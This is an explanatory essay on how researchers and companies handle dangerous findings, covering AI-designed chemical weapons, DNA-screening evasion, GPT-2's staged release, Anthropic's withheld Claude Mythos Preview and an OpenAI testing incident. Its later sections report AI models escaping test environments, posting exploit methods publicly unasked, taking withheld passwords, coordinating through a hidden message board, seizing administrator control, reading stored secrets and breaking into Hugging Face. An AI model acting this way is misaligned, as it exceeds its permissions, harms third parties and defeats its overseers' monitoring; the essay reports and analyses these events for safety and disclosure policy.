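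Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* points out that drug designers face problems with stability, raw materials and manufacturing, which explain why AI had not yet produced miracle cures and probably would not soon produce apocalyptic poisons. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre," given how many such weapons already exist. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes on scientific ethics, told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are so toxic that it isn't clear a more toxic one would make much difference.

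Urbina conceded much of this. He told The Verge that some of the predictions would be wrong, that making a molecule was a further barrier, and that he did not expect AI-driven chemical warfare any time soon. Ekins replied that the software had rediscovered VX, which was enough to show that the method worked and a good reason to stop. He added that drug companies are under pressure to make and test the molecules their AI proposes, and that some might not have the same ethical check. He also worried that doctors would not recognise a new agent. This partly answers Kovac, because an unfamiliar poison could be worse than VX without being more toxic.

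*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, separates two claims that the press coverage often combined. It concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool, but not that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody made or tested any. That seems right, since the figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions.

The critics' request for stronger evidence is harder to satisfy, because Ekins and Urbina could have supplied it only by continuing the work that Wolpe thought they were right to stop. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria had the same difficulty.

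Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, thinks researchers should probably leave any move from a computer result to real biology to professional threat assessors working under security classification. He was writing about DNA, but the advice suits chemistry too. Assessors could have judged whether any of the new molecules was practical to make, and told the public only their general conclusion. They would have needed to see at least part of the list, so by refusing to share it with the government, Ekins also made it harder to find out whether his critics were right.

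### A question nobody had asked

The four authors called themselves naive. They admitted that the company's earlier projects on Ebola and neurotoxins could have alerted them to possible misuse, but had not. Urbina told Chemistry World that they had looked for guidance on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and were surprised to find none.

Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, told the magazine that the shock among drug researchers surprised him more than the result did. He considered the experiment a fairly natural piece of red-teaming, which means trying to make a system do harm in order to find and fix its weaknesses. He thought that treating it as an afterthought showed how far behind the field was. He advises a British programme for new AI companies that asks each one, in its first weeks, how people might misuse its technology and how it would respond.

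Evans (2022), who is not the Evans who criticized the bird flu papers, argues in *When All Research Is Dual Use* that whether anyone asks such questions depends as much on institutional culture, money and politics as on the science. What happened at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals supports this. Its staff had the skill to notice the problem, and Urbina says they saw how to misuse their models within five minutes of discussing it, but nobody had given them a reason to discuss it until the invitation arrived.

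Ekins later became less certain about the experiment itself. In his slides, he credits the article with drawing more people into discussions of dual use, and then asks, "should it have even happened?" He recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting such work, and deciding in advance whether and how to share the results. He also lists those who contacted him afterwards, including the FBI, military agencies and an international group that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. These contacts show that the warning reached people with influence, but not that any of those people reduced the danger.

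The company could probably have used a less hazardous demonstration. The article's main point was that someone could easily redirect the software, and the company could have shown this with a harmless property that drug designers avoid, such as a bitter taste. It would then have had no list of possible weapons to protect. The result would have been less convincing without VX, and the White House would probably not have called. But the company could have shown the harmless version to Spiez Laboratory first and asked whether the conference needed more.

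### Redesigned toxins and DNA orders

Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it. Many of these companies use screening software, which compares each order with databases of dangerous sequences and flags possible matches. In the fall of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could rework a known toxin so that the software would no longer recognise it. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, began to investigate while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity.

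Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the project's name comes from the idea of rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. The researchers started with the toxin ricin. To test their designs, they approached two leading suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and dealt directly with senior leaders, including the chief executives. The redesigned sequences passed the existing filters. Wittmann said he was not necessarily surprised.

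*'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the larger study covered 72 legally controlled proteins, including botulinum toxin. The team generated more than 70,000 DNA sequences from these proteins and ran them through screening programs, but never manufactured any of them. The programs often flagged the original toxins but missed many of the altered versions. One program flagged only about 23% of the variants, and some tests detected none of the ricin variants.

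After the team warned of the problem, most makers of screening software upgraded their products. Average detection rose to 72% of the sequences, and the upgraded programs caught nearly all of the designs judged most hazardous. The missed sequences matter less if they would not have worked as toxins.

The main uncertainty in the study is whether the designs would have worked. The team used computer predictions to judge how hazardous each one was, so the results show what the screening software detects, not how many of the sequences would produce a working poison. A design that passes the filter may fail in the laboratory, just as a molecule from MegaSyn may turn out to be harmless. But the team could show that the software had a gap, and the companies could repair it, without a working toxin.

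The two researchers also avoided the mistakes that Millett had warned about in September 2024, while their project was still confidential. Millett works at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that took part in the project, so his standard is not fully independent of it. He argued that someone who finds a gap in DNA screening should not:

- announce it publicly before there is a repair;
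- set a deadline that the companies cannot meet;
- demand a reward for reporting it;
- test it on a company's system without permission;
- turn it into a real biological hazard.

The warning about permission is especially important for a researcher working alone. A company that receives a suspicious order cannot tell a well-meaning test from an attempt to obtain a weapon. Millett adds that prosecutors rarely charge security researchers under computer laws, but may be less lenient under laws against weapons of mass destruction. Just acquiring a controlled gene could be a crime, whatever the researcher's intention.

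### Who could safely know

A small group at the workshop agreed that the ricin result was biology's equivalent of a zero-day vulnerability. Horvitz and Wittmann then brought together people who could work on a fix. Microsoft lists twelve contributors from eight organisations, including the two DNA suppliers, several makers of screening software and IBBIS.

Jake Beal, a contributor from RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, asked whom the team could safely tell and how dangerous the information was. The team decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. Beal compared these people to guests already in a room, whom a door could not keep out, but he saw no reason to open the door to everyone outside.

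This rule sensibly focuses on how much a person would gain from hearing the secret. Someone who can already repeat the work gains little and may be able to help with the repair. But a skilled person may have bad intentions, and an expert who had never thought of the problem would still learn where to look. The team also needed help from people such as the executives of the DNA companies, whether or not they could have done the experiment themselves. A researcher applying the rule should therefore also ask what each person would contribute and whether anyone can vouch for them.

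The rule also implies that the secret could easily have come out. If an expert could repeat the work in hours, another group could have found the same gap at any time and published it. Kaminsky had the same problem in 2008. Horvitz took advice from Microsoft's security staff, who were used to handling undisclosed software flaws.

The team spent ten months confidentially developing the tests and repairs, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). That is more than three times Project Zero's 90-day limit. The whole project stayed confidential for about two years. Microsoft says it kept the project confidential until the protections were in place and widely adopted.

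Millett's reason for this patience is that some gaps in DNA screening may take longer to fix than software flaws, and others may be impossible to fix. The public could therefore learn of a danger that nobody can remove when a disclosure deadline expires. He leaves open whether a longer deadline might work.

The companies had no deadline, so they needed another reason to act quickly. Horvitz could speak to their chief executives, and a DNA supplier does not want to be the company that sold somebody a toxin gene. A graduate student with the same result could rely on that concern, but she would not have Horvitz's access to the executives. She would do better to ask her supervisor or her university's biosafety office to approach an organisation such as IBBIS than to write to a supplier's customer service address. Millett wrote in 2024 that the field would soon need a reliable system for such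 reports, and the Paraphrase Project succeeded largely because its leaders could improvise one.

The team still had to decide how much to publish. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted the team to withhold details that could help someone evade the screening. The team published the findings in *Science* on 2 October 2025 and put the sensitive data and code under tiered access.

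### How the tiered access works

Microsoft and IBBIS built the kind of system that was missing when the US biosecurity board proposed tiered access for the bird flu papers. As Microsoft describes it, a researcher who wants the data applies to IBBIS with her name, affiliation and intended use. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves the request, she signs an agreement suited to the data, including a promise not to disclose it, and then receives it.

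IBBIS sorts the material by how much harm it could do, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the most important software. A scientist who only wants to check a figure may therefore not need the programs that generated the sequences.

The arrangement also covers the long term. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and run the programme permanently, following the example of a century-long study of AI at Stanford University. This is an unusually practical step, because the promise to review requests depends on having money to pay reviewers.

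Unlike the laboratories that could not get the botulinum sequence, a sceptical scientist can apply for this data and test whether the upgraded software works as well as the team reported. Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access to handle an information hazard.

Microsoft published its description of the system four days after the paper, so it shows how the system is meant to work, not how the committee has treated real applicants. An independent researcher with no university or company behind her may find it harder to prove that she is legitimate. A non-disclosure agreement could also prevent an approved scientist from publishing a new weakness she finds, unless its terms say how she may report it, so she should settle that point before signing.

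The plan for declassification is also vague. Microsoft says it will happen when risks subside, but sets no date for checking whether they have. Committees rarely get into trouble for keeping something secret too long, so without such a date the material could stay restricted out of habit. There is also a possible conflict of interest, since critics of the study would have to request its data from IBBIS, which employs one of the study's contributors, Tessa Alexanian, and Microsoft funds the programme. The expert committee reduces this problem if its members are independent of both organisations.

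Other criticisms mainly concern the repair. Some DNA suppliers do not screen orders, Ticong reports, so better software does nothing to stop their customers. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, wants protections built into the protein-design tools themselves. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, thinks a focus on software flaws may distract people from governments' secret weapons programmes. His concern is reasonable, but a government with such a programme can probably make its own DNA, so screening was never likely to stop it and is more useful against people who have to buy what they need.

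### A disclosure ladder for alignment research

Researchers who study whether AI systems behave as intended also produce results that they may not want to publish in full. The July 2026 proposal to have a committee decide about restricted material also includes a four-level disclosure ladder. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treats openness as the default. A study can get full marks for transparency if it releases enough code and data for others to examine it properly. It can also get full marks while withholding some material if it lists what it withholds, justifies the decision, sets out protections and a way to obtain access, and states what would lead to a new decision.

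Neither of the two groups was following this proposal, which came later, but the conditions show where their approaches differed:

| Condition | Collaborations Pharmaceuticals | Paraphrase Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of withheld material | The article mentioned that it left out details of the method, and Ekins later confirmed that he was keeping the molecules | Data and code, sorted into tiers |
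| Justification | Somebody might make the molecules | Somebody might use the methods to evade screening |
| Protections and access | Encryption, and no access for anyone after the journal's review | Committee review and a signed agreement |
| Condition for a fresh decision | None announced | A fall in risk, with no date for checking |

The company scored low on access partly because it had few resources. It was small, had no outside body ready to hold the list, and could not have paid for a permanent committee. It could still have announced, at no cost, a date for reconsidering its decision.

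AI companies withhold results for commercial reasons as well as for safety, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies. The alignment proposal also has to deal with this problem, which hardly arose in the Paraphrase Project. The ladder covers both reasons. Asking for a specific justification and a condition for release should make it harder to present a trade secret as a hazard, since a company with a real safety concern can usually say what would remove it. A determined company could still write a vague condition, so somebody outside the company needs the power to reject it.

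Access for outsiders may matter even more in alignment research than in biology, because independent checking seems to be rare in alignment. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. If outsiders seldom check even published results, they are unlikely to check restricted ones unless somebody arranges it.

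The evidence for the proposal is still thin. In a trial on eight papers, different assessors mostly agreed on the scores (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This suggests that people can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't yet show that the rules prevent misuse or that companies will accept them. An engineer who has found a dangerous capability doesn't have to wait for her company to adopt the whole scheme. When she escalates the result, she can put the four conditions on one page: which logs she has restricted and why, who may see them and how to request access, and the date for reviewing the decision.

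## Holding back a language model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but did not release the full version. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to fear of malicious use, such as generating fake news, spam and fake accounts. OpenAI released a much smaller version as an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

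OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit who would do so first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal for full release, argued that withholding details achieves little without other controls, because someone else will independently make the same discovery within years, if not months. In May OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages. The next month a student in Germany announced that he had replicated the largest one.

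### Connor Leahy's replica

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had taught himself machine learning. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on his copy of GPT-2, and Google gave him free use of its specialised computers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he promised to publish the full-size model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to."

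He explained himself in a separate essay of about 11,000 words. Among other things, he thought a public model might push people to deal with the misinformation they already saw online. He asked readers to prove him wrong, promised to change course if they did, and read every reply.

His promise covered only the full-size model. He had already published his code, instructions for assembling the training text, and a smaller model, which was still slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released by then. Anyone with enough computing power could have used these to build a full-size model.

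Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and two of the researchers who built GPT-2 talked with Leahy for about an hour. They described possible dangers and told him the company had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested. He appreciated their openness, but they did not persuade him to hold the model back.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, did persuade Leahy, with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. The researcher said that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that the field would need accepted safety norms before then. If researchers lost credit or customers whenever they delayed a release, they would all cut corners to avoid falling behind, so they had to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns, even those that turned out to be wrong. On 13 June, a week after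 publishing his plan, Leahy announced that he would not release the model.

He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. He deferred to people he disagreed with when little was at stake, so that the habit would exist when the stakes were higher. This is a good reason to wait a few months, provided the company can say what would end the delay.

The replica also turned out to be much weaker than the original. His *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports tests that OpenAI helped him run. On two tests where lower scores are better, his model scored 43.79 to OpenAI's 18.67 and 109.47 to OpenAI's 8.63. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February.

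Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper as closely as he could, so he assumed that his model was as good as OpenAI's. He had also let training text leak into his test data and relied on measures whose mathematics he did not understand. "I got cold feet once I realized what I was sitting on," he wrote. If he had asked an experienced colleague to test the model before he announced anything, he might have learned that it had no dangerous capability.

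Some readers suspected that Leahy was giving a flattering reason for withdrawing a failed model. He answered that the failure had, if anything, tempted him to publish, since it removed most of the danger. He withheld the model because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one, and because releasing it would contradict what he was now telling others. He called the decision mostly symbolic, which seems fair, since it protected almost nobody directly.

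Readers also disagreed about whether Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before announcing a release date. A private message is more courteous, and it leaves room to publish later if nobody answers. But the researcher who changed Leahy's mind contacted him only because he had gone public. A student in the same position could write to the company first, wait a week, and then explain her plan publicly while leaving the release date open.

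### The replica from Brown University

That August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size replica of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that neither student had worked on language models before. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google provided it. Their model scored close to OpenAI's on most tests.

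They gave two main reasons for publishing. OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't. They also argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by language models, so defenders needed one too. They had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team with technical questions, without success. If someone at OpenAI had answered, the company could at least have asked them to wait, as it had asked Leahy.

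After about ten weeks, the release made the restraint of Leahy and several groups irrelevant. OpenAI reported in August that it knew of more than five groups that had copied the model at full size without publishing it. Only one group had to publish to end the secrecy, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse.

The comparison is imperfect, because this release may not have done more harm than good. OpenAI had just released a version about half the size of the full model and had found it roughly as good as the full model at producing fake news articles, so Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned that their copy would add little to the danger. They had evidence that Leahy did not have in June, so they were not simply more optimistic than he was. But their release did set back the habit of waiting that he had hoped to encourage.

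OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms had not appeared by then and that alternatives were already available. The nine months had produced some useful work. In its August follow-up, OpenAI listed a tool for detecting machine-written text and a joint project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group. But defenders had nothing like a software patch to install in the meantime. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was so easy to copy that the staged release had not been particularly useful, though it might set a precedent.

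Clark later reconsidered the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) discusses in *GPT-2 five years later*. He compared forecasting AI to betting on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Clark was by then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. In April 2026, Anthropic also withheld a model, with far more evidence of danger.

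### What Anthropic's testers found

While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, early signs suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company added a step it had never used before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on its tests, describes how staff kept the first usable version from most colleagues for 24 hours while specialists checked whether it might damage the company's own systems. The specialists recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

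A small team then spent several weeks running the model on real software. They did not rely on their usual tests because the model had reached nearly the top score on most of them, and the answers might have been in its training data. The model could not have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. Looking for unreported flaws is therefore a good way for a tester to settle whether a surprising score reflects a real capability, provided she has a safe place to run the test and permission to examine the software.

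*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The team believed it had thousands more serious flaws to report. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, found about 500 in open-source software.

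The larger change was in exploits, which are working attacks built on a flaw. The team compared the two models on flaws in Firefox that its makers had already repaired:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Complete control of fully patched open-source programs | None | 10 |

Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Claude Mythos Preview one evening to find a serious flaw, and the next morning they found a complete, working exploit. This result may matter more than the totals, because it suggests that many more people could carry out an attack.

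The testers behind the Firefox figure had removed several of the browser's defences, so these exploits would not have given anyone control of an ordinary user's computer. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two flaws. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that once testers removed them, the model generally made only partial progress.

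Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model to attack software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. A month earlier they had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. So they expected a strong model, but probably not such a large jump in exploiting flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), members of the team recall being most worried by the model's ability to carry an attack through from a single flaw to the end.

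Outsiders confirmed much of this. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building exploits, and placed the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

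### The email to Sam Bowman

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was eating a sandwich in a park when he received an email from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it had got out of its test environment, a computer system that was supposed to have almost no internet access.

The testers had instructed the model to try to leave the closed system and to message the researcher in charge if it succeeded. The model did not get everything it would have needed to run independently of Anthropic. The computer it broke out of was separate from the one that held the model itself, and it showed no ability to reach that second computer or Anthropic's other internal systems.

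Anthropic was more concerned that the model, without being asked, had posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. The test had created an information hazard without anyone choosing to disclose anything. Anyone planning such a test should decide beforehand how to find and remove whatever the model leaves behind.

The company's staff later recorded a few dozen significant incidents while using the model in their own work, nearly all with early versions. In some, the model obtained passwords or other access that staff had deliberately withheld. They admit that they didn't know how risky those versions were when they started using them, and that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent." The 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour, partly because it involved few people and could not reproduce very long tasks. Staff found that behaviour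 only because they kept monitoring the model after it passed the review.

### Who raised the finding and who decided

Twenty-six people signed the red team's account, but neither it nor the system card identifies who first raised the alarm or who made the final decision. Broadly, the testers documented what the model could do with real software, and the company then decided, based on those findings, to give it only to a small number of partners. Cheng and colleagues confirm that the model's skill with exploits was one of the main reasons for that decision.

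Anthropic states that its written safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Under that policy, a designated officer makes the final judgment on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and the company had concluded that these risks remained low. The release decision was therefore discretionary. A tester who checked only the risks named in the policy might have found no reason to object to a normal launch.

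On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model only for security work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that protect open-source software.

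The team also had to report the flaws. Human contractors checked the most serious ones before anyone contacted the software's maintainers, to avoid overwhelming them with bad reports. By the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Carlini and colleagues described most of the rest only in general terms.

They backed up these vague descriptions by publishing hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. It is practically impossible to recover the document from a well-made hash, but once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that it is the same one. The team promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A lone researcher can also do this for free, to prove later what she knew and when. But even a vague label such as "exploit for a major browser" is an idea hazard.

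Like the mousepox researchers, Anthropic did not fully control when its news became public. *Fortune* obtained an early draft of the announcement several weeks before Anthropic published it.

### How access widened

On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, and within ten days OpenAI announced a restricted model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Its GPT-5.5, launched by early June, came close to an early version of Mythos Preview on several security tests. Epoch AI found that the version given to Glasswing's partners was still much better at building exploits.

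Anthropic released a slightly stronger successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after withholding the original. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company at first offered it only to selected Glasswing partners and sold a second version, Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards. On 12 June a US government export-control order led to the suspension of both models, according to Bike4Mind's product documentation page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

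By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Anthropic rated the 5.1 models as its strongest yet in computer security. Approved users faced fewer automatic blocks than the public. The members of Glasswing, which had begun as an emergency arrangement for about 50 organisations, moved into this permanent scheme.

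Nine weeks is a short head start, but these defenders could use it to find flaws that could then be repaired, unlike those who waited for GPT-2, who had no such work to do. Epoch AI found that the number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing paid for a great deal of extra searching, so the increase may be due as much to that funding as to the model.

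### Objections to the decision

Many people had dismissed OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, and the same suspicion returned in 2026. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz," though he thought the caution was probably justified this time. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI acted in 2019 on a general worry about what a text generator might do, whereas Anthropic knew of specific flaws that attackers could exploit if anyone with a credit card could use the model.

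Understanding AI suggests two more motives. Anthropic was short of computing power and the model was expensive to run, so it may not have been able to serve everyone. Keeping the model private also stopped competitors from learning from it. Either motive could exist alongside real concern. But they mean Anthropic gave up less by withholding the model than it seemed to, and a company with spare computing power and a weaker position might have decided differently on the same evidence.

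Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained on Schneier on Security that the public had seen only Mythos Preview's successes. Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but it did not report how often the model flagged flaws that did not exist. Other researchers had found that models able to spot nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. If Mythos Preview did the same, an attacker or defender would still need experts to separate the real flaws from the false ones.

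Their criticism is sound. The 198 reports had already passed the model's own check, so they reveal little about its unfiltered output. The testers can partly answer it for the flaws they mainly looked for, errors in how a program uses memory, because an automatic tool can confirm that such an error is real. Later reports from users were also fairly reassuring. The security company Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, both saw few false alarms.

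The curl results also show why one rate would not settle the question. The model reported five flaws in curl, of which one was real, and that one was minor. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so few real flaws remained and a few false alarms made up most of the list. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. The security company Aisle reported that small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, although recognising a flaw that someone else has found is probably easier than finding it first. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large improvement at exploiting flaws, but that its improvement at finding them is uncertain.

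A third complaint was that Glasswing favoured large companies. Schneier and Lie accepted that it made sense to let the makers of the most common software repair it first. But they pointed out that an attacker who knew medical devices or industrial machinery could use such a model to search for flaws in systems that Anthropic's engineers did not understand. The people who relied on those systems had no say in who was protected first. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, and access for academic and specialist researchers.

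Anthropic's donations and its offer of access to open-source maintainers address some of this, but they do little for a small manufacturer of hospital equipment. The company wrote that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Choosing 50 organisations in a few weeks was defensible as a first step, because a fairer process would have used up part of a nine-week lead.

### What individual testers contributed

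The testers at Anthropic mainly contributed evidence their managers could act on, and they did not have to overrule anyone or take their concern outside the company. When the standard tests stopped being informative, they designed harder ones. They also tested finding a flaw separately from exploiting it, and ran the previous model on the same task. The previous model produced two exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. That comparison needs almost no technical explanation, which helps when the people deciding are not security specialists.

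Some of them also warned others before the model was public. In March Nicholas Carlini told a computer security conference that language models might be the most significant development in security since the internet, and ended by saying, "I don't care where you help. Just please help." He was speaking about the models that already existed. An employee who cannot discuss an unreleased product can often still describe where the field is going.

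It is hard to tell how much any one of the 26 signatories changed, since somebody else would probably have run the same tests if one of them had been away. As a group they seem to have mattered a great deal, because the written policy would not have stopped the launch and the leadership needed some other reason to stop it. Leahy, by contrast, had complete control over his model and decided alone what to do with it, but his decision hardly affected what the public could obtain.

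The testers also had the authority to publish a false-alarm rate, but didn't. The rate would have revealed nothing about any unrepaired flaw, and its absence became the critics' best argument. A tester who helps write such an announcement can ask a sceptical colleague which missing number an outsider would notice first, then publish that number or explain why she can't.

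## Warnings that did not stop the work: OpenAI, May to July 2026

The testers of Claude Mythos Preview had managers waiting for their results. At OpenAI a few months later, employees noticed signs of danger during ordinary work, and the tests continued. In July 2026, models in a test of their hacking ability reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

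Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw models using the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
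| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage found a serious compromise |
| 7 July | Security tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

### Late May: the first sighting

By 26 May, models in training had found a way to reach the internet that OpenAI had not intended. Around then, an internal team noticed some of this activity and also saw a model using an improvised message board. Copies of the models, which were supposed to work separately, were leaving each other notes there on a shared server.

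OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, what it recommended, or whether it could have stopped the training run. Someone may have argued for a pause and lost, or everyone may have treated the sighting as a bug to fix later.

Closing the route in May might have achieved more than any later step. The model that did most of the damage in July was trained while the route was open, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some similar behaviour. But the models had also learned to get around restrictions in other tasks, so closing the route earlier might not have produced a safer model.

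### 27 June: the test continues

A month later, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack flawed software. They learned that the models were using the shared server as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required."

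OpenAI does not give their reason. They may have expected a hacking test to set off a security alarm. The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, perhaps the researchers running the test, but OpenAI does not say who.

The models had taken administrator control of the server the day before. The responders seem to have missed this, since OpenAI says they found the evidence only on 5 July. If so, they thought the problem was much milder than it was. A pause would have given them time to look further. Instead, heavy activity continued for another week, until the server failed.

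### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

After the outage, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline the same day, cancelled the models' credentials and blocked the flaw. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Tests resumed the next day.

This response left the dangerous capability in place, because models that had found one software flaw could look for another. It would have been quick and responsible if the flaw had been the only problem. The models were back on the internet by 8 July.

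The restart is harder to defend than the advice on 27 June, because the staff knew how serious the compromise was by the time work restarted. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or whether anyone objected. It says that the message board and the importance of the models' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time."

Yet the May team had seen activity on the board and the June responders had traced it, so two groups of employees had information that the leaders handling the July outage lacked. The reason is not documented. Perhaps nobody reported the board, or a report stopped with a middle manager, or the leaders received it among many other details and did not see why it mattered. OpenAI's statement covers only the leaders responsible for incidents, so it does not establish what the top executives knew.

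### 19 to 21 July: stopping the tests

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not learn of its own role until a week after the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

A security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July finally led staff to stop the tests, starting at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the models read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because responders first had to work out which test was responsible.

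On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the models' saved files and called the company, which confirmed the connection. OpenAI blocked the test from running again that day. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### The emails to executives

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company introduced no further security measures.

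Journalists saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are well documented, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word. It is also unclear whether either employee was on the team that saw the internet access in May, and their emails were about monitoring in general rather than that incident.

The warnings identified a real gap in monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, acknowledges that the company already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after it knew what to look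 for.

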